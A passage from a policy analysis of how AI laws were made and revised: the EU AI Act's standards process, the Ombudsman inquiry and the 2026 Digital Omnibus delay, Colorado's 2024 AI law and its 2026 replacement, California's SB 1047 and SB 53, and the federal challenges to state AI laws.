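| Companies and business associations | 352 |
| Civil society groups, including 22 trade unions | 160 |
| Universities and research bodies | 152 |
| Public authorities | 73 |
| Others | 72 |

Businesses outnumbered civil society groups among respondents by 2.2 to one, about the same ratio as in the Australian and American consultations on AI. Most respondents agreed that existing law had gaps or that Europe needed a new law.

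The Commission then compared several options in an impact assessment, a study of what a proposal would cost and achieve. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first version in December 2020 and accepted a revised one the following March. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, spent more than two and a half years on the text. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and Parliament added duties for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in November 2023, when European AI companies were lobbying against them, but the December deal kept a version of them. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the governments approved it unanimously in May.

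Campaigners got only part of what they wanted from the AI Act. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital and human rights groups, calls a clause that lets companies decide that their own systems are not high-risk "a huge victory for industry lobbyists". Yet the same paper describes the Act as the result of years of compromise among legislators, civil society, academia and industry. Procedural justice theory predicts this kind of acceptance from people who have lost on some points. But the groups were defending the Act against changes they liked less, so they had a tactical reason to praise how legislators had made it.

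### Private bodies write the details

The Act's requirements are general. A company that sells hiring software must manage the risks and use suitable data, for example, but the Act does not specify how to test for bias or how much bias is too much. Since 1985, European product laws have mostly left such details to harmonised standards. The Commission asks a standards body to write them, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must presume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that the method is good enough.

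In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national standards institutes, which appoint experts to a joint committee, JTC 21, and cast the final votes. Like standards for toys or lifts, these involve judgements about safety, but they also involve judgements about fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make discretionary choices about the right level of protection for these rights.

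The Commission had first asked for the standards by April 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was later than August 2026, when companies were supposed to start complying. A small group probably works faster, but it leaves less room for participants who can't afford to attend every meeting.

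### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, published a count of 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies. Only 13 (9 per cent) represented civil society, and 23 (16 per cent) came from universities.

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different breakdown in February 2026, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be accurate if the categories overlap. For example, a self-employed consultant who advises technology companies might count as a consultancy in the first and an independent in the second. The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts, or people from companies may have been less likely to answer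 the questionnaire.

Outsiders can't settle whether business had most of the seats, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics and that the platform's list of members does not give their employers. Unlike the participants in the experiment on parliamentary hearings, a member of the public who looked for the answer would find two incompatible headlines and no list of names.

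The Commission also argued that a large role for industry is reasonable, since standards need technical expertise and companies are their main users. It listed four organisations that receive EU money to represent other interests in all kinds of standards, not only those for AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the group working on risk management |
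| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

These roles matter somewhat because whoever leads a working group can influence what it discusses. But small businesses also represent business interests, so representation is less balanced than it first looks.

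The Commission has rejected at least one ready-made standard, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, as a substitute for one of the European standards. It did so because the Act deals with risks of harm to people, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to an organisation's own aims. The decision is evidence that the Commission checks the content of standards, something the US aviation authority often failed to do with Boeing's work.

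### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but can't overrule them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho thought this hard to reconcile with two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

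In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role and reported that seven of its officials had observed the committee's work without drafting anything. But it refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude AI companies from the committee. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

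The point about conflicts of interest has some merit, but it doesn't justify keeping the names secret. An engineer from a technology company can sit on the committee and still disclose their employer. CEN and CENELEC instead tell participants, in their code of conduct, not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) exists to open up the process, but even it has to refer readers to their national standards body for details because the projects are confidential. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but only after the committee has finished writing it.

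In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee, but she kept the question of transparency open. On 25 November she closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of the standards before approving them. She encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so.

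The Commission may soon have a better way to do this. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation on standards to replace the 2012 one, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes its aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. Parliament and the governments could add a duty to publish affiliations, but a faster process could leave outsiders less time to take part.

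### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In the EU, an omnibus is a proposal that amends several laws at once. The Commission proposed ten such packages in 2025 to cut paperwork for companies. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and a Commission spokesman said there would be none. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's economy, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI.

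The European Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards and other compliance tools were available, or at a final deadline if they were not. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, and negotiators agreed on 7 May to use fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June, and the amendment came into force on 27 July. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the Act itself.

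| Subject | 2024 Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies instead, with AI requirements to follow |
| Systems that companies themselves decide are not high-risk | Public register gives the company's reasons and the countries concerned | Register stays, without those two details |
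| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Allowed for high-risk systems | Allowed for other AI too, under conditions |
| Simpler compliance for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized companies | Also firms with fewer than 750 staff and turnover under €150 million |
| Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Required of some users of high-risk systems | Still required, but can refer to a data protection assessment |
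| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems for making them, from 2 December 2026 |

The delay for the listed uses is 16 months, although campaigners usually call it 15. Its effect could last much longer, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when those duties take effect, unless their makers substantially modify them. *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), predicts that some companies will rush products out before December 2027 for this reason. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could escape duties that would apply to the same tool if it were sold a month later.

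The Commission had wanted to abolish the registration duty for companies that declare their systems not high-risk. It estimated the saving at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year, which implies only 1,485 companies. Parliament and the Council refused, and they also kept the fundamental rights assessments that some companies wanted to remove. The earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. On 2 August 2026 the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

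The 2026 amendment weakened the AI Act without dismantling it. The Act failed the first test of durability because its largest group of duties did not take effect on the dates the law originally set. Most of those duties remain in the law, but it will not be clear until the end of 2027 whether companies have to meet them.

### Two views of how the amendment was made

Critics object to both the amendment's content and how the Commission prepared it. The Commission did no impact assessment. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out that the Commission's supporting document estimated the savings for companies but not the costs to anyone else. For example, the document estimated that companies would save €222.75 million a year by no longer having to ensure that staff understood AI, but it did not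 count the cost to governments, which were supposed to offer training instead.

The Commission also relied on "reality checks", meetings about how rules work in practice. ECNL reports that the Commission invited mainly companies and left out civil society. The AI Act had provided for an Advisory Forum where companies, researchers and civil society would advise the Commission, but the Commission had still not set it up when the negotiators reached their deal in May 2026. EDRi argues that reopening a law before it applies turns its implementation into a second round of legislation, in which the best-organised lobbies have the advantage.

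The Commission answered that its changes were targeted and technical, so there were no alternative policies worth comparing. That is reasonable for a change of date, but much less so for deleting a public register or allowing wider use of sensitive data. The Commission's arguments about timing were better. The standards were late, many governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and companies needed to know what they had to do. The Commission had also invited written comments for four weeks in September and October 2025, before it published the proposal. It could only propose the amendment, which an elected Parliament and 27 governments agreed to after rejecting parts of it.

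The Commission's critics sometimes cite the Ombudsman's November 2025 finding of maladministration against it. That finding concerned three other sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy, for which the Commission had skipped impact assessments because it considered the proposals urgent. It had also given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. For the AI amendment, the Commission argued instead that the changes were too technical to need an assessment, and the Ombudsman has not ruled on that argument.

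The finding is still relevant to the Commission's methods. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed those cases in June, Anjinho doubted whether reality checks allow balanced representation of everyone affected. She also could not yet judge the Commission's plan to treat "targeted initiatives" differently from major new laws. The AI amendment would presumably have counted as a targeted initiative.

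In a further complaint about access, four civil society organisations alleged to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI involved a conflict of interest (see the Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026).

### Unfairness, unreadiness or pressure

Perceived unfairness does not seem to have brought about the reopening. Companies asked for a delay and complained mostly about cost and uncertainty, while the groups that complained about procedure, in the standards committee and later in the amendment, wanted the high-risk duties to start on time. The Ombudsman's inquiry can't have prompted the amendment either, because it began in September 2025, when the campaign for a pause was already under way, and ended four months after the amendment took effect.

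The Act's rules for general-purpose models offer a useful comparison. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting a code of practice for these models, under independent chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised that process too, for giving the largest developers privileged access, and Meta refused to sign the code. But the code was ready in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began, and the amendment did not change those duties. Critics accused big companies of having too much influence in both cases, but the duties that legislators postponed were the ones whose technical details were missing.

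The best explanation for the new dates is therefore that the standards were not ready. In February 2025, before the companies' campaign, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission then added to the delay by missing its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

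Still, the Act doesn't oblige companies to use standards, and it allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing specifications for a dozen difficult subjects in a few months might have been impossible. But a Commission that wanted to keep to its timetable would probably have started on a substitute in 2025, when it already knew about the delay.

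Late standards also don't explain the shorter register entries, the weaker duty on staff training or the concessions to medium-sized companies. Pressure from industry and governments explains these changes better, most clearly in the case of machinery. EDRi says intense lobbying by industry and the German government made machinery the main dispute in the last negotiations. EDRi was campaigning against the amendment, so it had reason to emphasise this, but Germany's large machinery industry gives its account some support. President Trump also put pressure on Europe in August 2025 by threatening tariffs over digital rules that he thought discriminated against American companies. But American developers got no relief from the duties on general-purpose models, which affect them most. European manufacturers seem to have had more influence on this amendment than American AI companies.

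The companies on the standards committee benefited from the delay, but nobody has produced evidence that they caused it on purpose, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of intent. Writing the first standards of their kind by consensus among dozens of experts is slow enough to explain the delay on its own.

Political priorities had also changed. The Jacques Delors Centre reports that many leaders in the European People's Party, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's conservative group, thought that regulation in her first term had gone too far. The 2024 election then moved Parliament to the right. Research on American laws suggests that bipartisan support protects a law from repeal, but the 523 votes for the AI Act did not protect its deadlines for long. Many who voted for it in March 2024 could support a delay without feeling that they had changed their minds,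 since postponing a duty looks more modest than abolishing it. Colorado's legislators had the same option, and they also postponed their AI law before it applied.

### Where public opinion mattered

Little evidence suggests that the public wanted the delay. Germans, the only EU citizens in the seven-country experiment on AI rules, strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, yet their government pushed hardest to loosen the rules for machinery. The government may not have defied its voters, however, because few people outside the industry would have known that machinery was under discussion, and the experiment did not cover dates or registers.

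Public anger probably affected one part of the amendment. In January 2026 there was an outcry across Europe because users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real women and children with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban systems that make such images, but the law that negotiators agreed in May 2026 did. Legislators could respond within months because a suitable bill was already before them.

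EDRi accepts that these harms are severe but objects to how the ban was adopted. The Act has its own procedure for adding prohibitions, a yearly review by the Commission, and EDRi thinks a proper review would have allowed consultation with the people affected. EDRi also fears that the wording could restrict lawful sexual content. Because the groups disliked parts of the wording too, this is not a clear case of people getting the result they wanted and still objecting to the procedure. Although the ban was made in a hurry, it may well last longer than the delayed duties, because a politician who tried to repeal it would have to explain why.

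The Commission is also reviewing all its digital laws in a "digital fitness check", due in early 2027, which could lead to further changes to the Act before the high-risk duties begin. If the standards are ready by then and companies still ask for more time, late standards will no longer be a reason for a second postponement.

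## State AI laws in Colorado and California

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad AI law of any American state, and the EU's governments gave final approval to the AI Act. Like the EU, Colorado postponed its law's main duties before they took effect, but it then replaced the whole law. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on the most capable models in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later, which has been in force since January 2026. Each state tried twice to regulate the same subject, using a different procedure each time.

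### Colorado's 2024 law

Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI that companies, schools and public bodies use in "consequential" decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended it. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact.

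The bill came near the end of the legislature's 2024 session, and business groups objected to its speed as well as its content. On 7 May the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto, complaining that legislators had rushed it through without checking where existing law fell short. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote that the industry had "very little opportunity" to test the bill and comment on it, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

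The industry had a voice. Members of a local AI interest group testified against the bill at the Capitol, and trade groups sent comments. But in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), lenders and other businesses wrote that the great majority of their concerns "remain unaddressed". Like participants in GM Nation?, they complained mainly that taking part had changed little.

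Consumer advocates had a different complaint about the bill's origins. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the bill went back to model legislation written by Workday, a human resources software company. Workday said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The Colorado bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Both accounts could be true. Workday congratulated Polis on the law, so industry was not united against it.

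Governor Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 with a letter explaining his reservations. He was counting on the 1 February 2026 start date to leave time for improvements. Within a month he, the bill's sponsor, Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the law, had promised in writing to revise it. This gave opponents good reason to keep lobbying instead of preparing to comply.

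### Two groups try to fix it

The legislature gave the job to a task force, and when that failed Polis appointed a working group of his own.

| | Legislature's task force | Governor's working group |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | August 2024 to January 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Members | 26, including four lawmakers and some lobbyists | 18 or 19 (reports differ), with no lawmakers or lobbyists |
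| Led by | Rodriguez, the law's sponsor | A professional facilitator |
| Openness | Published its presentations and meeting summaries | Met behind closed doors |
| Result | Agreement on a few minor changes | Unanimous agreement on a replacement |

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the disputed points by how close the members were to agreement. They remained firmly divided on seven, including the duty of care, the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, and whether companies should get a chance to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. The public record shows who was heard. At the October 2024 meeting, for example, companies, investors and trade groups gave ten presentations, while public-interest groups and academics gave three.

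Rodriguez introduced a revised bill on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended. It failed after technology companies and venture capitalists attacked it. Polis called a special session that August, where two competing bills failed over whether developers and deployers should each be fully liable for a joint violation. Legislators could agree only to move the law's start date to 30 June 2026. More than 50 civil society groups warned that delay would reward "intransigence" by companies in the negotiations, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* (2025).

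Polis's working group began that October, with members from three blocs: AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) reported that the format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed in August. A critic could have argued from this that business had designed the process, but two of the three blocs were not made up of AI companies, and only five people from the old task force took part, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025).

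Two members, the venture capitalist Adam Burrows and Sam Gilman of the nonprofit Community Economic Defense Project, worked together to carry proposals between the sides, with Burrows dealing with business. Burrows told The Gazette that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours of discussion. On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the members had agreed unanimously. Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored the 2024 law, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that many of the "yes" votes came with caveats.

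### What replaced it

Rodriguez turned the agreement into Senate Bill 26-189, which passed in under two weeks. The comparison below is based mainly on the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) and the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

| | 2024 law, which never applied | 2026 law, due to start on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | New duty of reasonable care | Existing discrimination law only |
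| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that AI is being used | Required | Required |
| After a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | A description of the AI's role, correction of data and, in some cases, human review |
| Private lawsuits under the law | Not allowed | Not allowed |

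Business gained most from the change, but the other side won something on liability. If an AI system contributes to unlawful discrimination, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their part in it, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way it was not meant to be used.

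The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May. Twelve supported the bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights group, the Colorado Technology Association and the state's hospital association. Ten asked for amendments, the facilitator was neutral, and nobody is listed as opposed. The ten included business lobbyists, unions and Consumer Reports, so some people on both sides thought they had given up too much in the compromise.

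The House passed the bill by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that the last vote came at 1:30 a.m. on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill two days later. Rodriguez told reporters that "everybody lost and everybody won", according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). A coalition of labour and consumer groups called the bill a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, said it did nowhere near enough, but voted for it because some regulation was better than none. Mabrey promised to raise the subject again and wants individuals to be able to sue.

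Weiser's office then had to write detailed rules before January. Its October draft would presume that an AI system had materially influenced a decision whenever a person reviewed the system's output about someone and the decision matched it. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer had looked independently at substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate system would trigger the presumption.

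In the same letter, the Chamber praised the office for engaging with business and for changing earlier drafts in response to comments. The Chamber still asked that the duties not apply until at least twelve months after the final rules, because Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional" violations.

### California after the veto

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with disasters rather than discrimination. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack with mass casualties.

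OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August 2024 Wiener removed a planned state agency, the criminal penalties for false statements, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but most of the industry stayed opposed. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a small specialised model could be as harmful as a large one.

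Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on the most capable models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, so advocates of strict rules had some reason to suspect that the group would lean towards industry.

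The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took written comments for three weeks, and issued the final version in June. The report did not support any particular bill, but it recommended that developers publish more about safety, that outsiders check their claims, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Most of these ideas went beyond what the industry had wanted, so Li's earlier criticism was a poor guide to the result.

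Wiener added most of the recommendations to a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
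| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes, for failing to take reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

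SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when companies break their own published plans. The July version also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed it, mainly because they wanted a single national standard.

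Newsom's explanation of the veto doesn't explain why he later signed SB 53, which uses the same measure of size he had criticised. SB 53 adds only a revenue test and a yearly review of the definitions to that measure. It drops the vetoed bill's liability, audit and shutdown provisions, which suggests that these were the real obstacle.

SB 53 took effect on time, which is one of the four tests of durability. There is much less evidence on enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published safety plan when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied this, and no fine seems to have followed.

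California has been adding to its AI rules. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, probably including outside evaluators and reports on loss-of-control incidents. Newsom also signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to check companies' safety claims. Some of the outside checking that Wiener gave up in 2025 may therefore come back.

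### Washington against the states

Both states were legislating under threat of a federal override. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. EPIC notes that Colorado's governor, Polis, supported the idea, while 40 state attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it. The bill would have suspended a law that Colorado was still trying to repair.

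On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise between the moratorium's Republican supporters had collapsed the night before and they stopped defending it. Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

Voters seem to have supported the states. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and a YouGov survey in late 2025 found that, by about three to one, voters opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws, with roughly a quarter of respondents unsure. The survey was conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the proposal, and few people had studied the proposal. Titone cited "poll after poll after poll" in favour of action when defending Colorado's law in August 2025, but the legislature delayed the law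 anyway.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. It also put some states' broadband funding at risk. The order singled out Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, though it can't cancel a state law.

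Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), xAI and the department argued that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* adds an equal protection claim, partly because the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither argument was about how Colorado made the law.

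Weiser agreed not to enforce the law while the case was pending, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser cannot take action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request. If the rules become final on 31 December and xAI uses all 28 days, even a ruling on the day it files would protect violations up to 11 February 2027, and a later ruling would extend the protection. The new law can therefore take effect on its official date without anyone risking a penalty.

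Colorado's replacement law dropped most of what xAI had challenged, so the case may be moot. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed it.

xAI has done worse against narrower laws. It sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, and the Justice Department supported it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ruling leaves the free speech question open, but Minnesota's ban took effect while Colorado's law never did. One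 difference is that Weiser had agreed to hold off, since almost everyone in Colorado expected to rewrite the law, whereas Minnesota defended its ban.

Neither xAI nor the Justice Department seems to have sued over SB 53. xAI sued California over a different law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a judge declined to block that law. By October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law to replace the states' rules.

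### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies that had failed to get Congress to block state AI laws could also try to influence who was elected to it. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments that favours one national framework over separate state laws. Meta set up its own groups for state elections, including one for California. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules.

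The clearest success for Leading the Future was the defeat of the New York legislator Alex Bores in a congressional primary. But the heavy spending against him may not have decided the race, and his state AI safety law remained law. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and those favouring safety rules did well. It also judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

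Campaign spending can influence legislators even if it defeats none of them, because they may avoid a subject that attracts hostile advertising. This influence would be hard to detect. The votes in Colorado were nearly unanimous and came six months before the election, so they don't show which members, if any, were worried about campaign money.

### Why the objections died down

Colorado tried twice to repair the same law, with the same governor and sponsor, so the two attempts come close to an experiment on procedure. The task force's open process failed, and the working group's closed one succeeded. If openness were what made people accept rules, the task force should have done better. Both groups included business and consumer advocates, but the working group gave each bloc recognised seats and excluded legislators. Negotiators can also make concessions more easily when their own members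 aren't watching.

However, the working group had advantages unrelated to its design. It could build on a year of work that had identified the disputes, and it had a firm deadline in June. Trump's order had also named the law in December, three months before the agreement. xAI sued three weeks after the agreement, so the lawsuit can't explain it, though it may have hurried the legislature along.

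The Colorado Technology Association called the 2024 process rushed, yet it praised the "intentional stakeholder engagement" behind the 2026 replacement, which went through the legislature in less than two weeks and finished in the middle of the night. Its complaint about speed was probably mainly an objection to the duties in the 2024 bill. Five months of negotiation, in which the association helped write the new text, probably also made the quick vote acceptable.

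The new law's content explains more of the business support. Burrows told The Gazette that all of the old law's onerous compliance and reporting requirements were gone. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce was particularly pleased with the new liability rules and the ban on private lawsuits, according to *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) in The Sum & Substance, a news site linked to the chamber. Some opposition to the 2024 law had also come from outside the technology industry. Roger Gose, who represented school administrators in the group, said that small and medium-sized districts had lacked the staff to comply. That was a problem with the law itself, and better consultation could have revealed it in 2024, before legislators had to repeal the law.

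Fairness can explain more about the civil rights and consumer groups, which supported the bill even though they lost the duty of care and the impact assessments. Procedural justice theory would predict that support. But the groups also had a practical reason to settle, because the alternative was probably another delay or a law held up in federal court. Mabrey's vote shows that a person can accept a law while thinking it inadequate. Nobody seems to have surveyed the groups or the public about whether the process was fair.

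In California the working group gave Newsom and Wiener a respectable basis for trying again, and its report shaped the duties in SB 53. But Wiener had already softened SB 1047 in 2024 without winning over most of the industry, and opposition shrank only after the liability provisions and audit requirements were removed. The largest developers had also published safety plans voluntarily before SB 53 required them, so compliance required little of them. The state privacy agency likewise held a long formal consultation on California's separate rules on automated decisions, which will apply from 1 January 2027, and narrowed its drafts after businesses and Newsom objected. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), these rules reach only fairly large businesses and only AI that substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law has no minimum business size and covers AI that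 merely assists a decision.

Weaker duties therefore seem to have removed most of the opposition in both states. The working groups helped decide which duties to drop and gave the sides a compromise they could defend. If this is right, an attempt to make the rules stricter may bring the opposition back. California will provide some evidence, since it is already moving toward stricter rules.

The record is very short. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and SB 26-189 is not yet in force. Colorado's 2024 law was on the books for less than two years and never took effect. Polis and Weiser both leave office in January 2027, just as SB 26-189 takes effect. Their successors will have to decide how hard to defend it against xAI and whether to keep Weiser's promise to go easy on companies that are still learning to comply.
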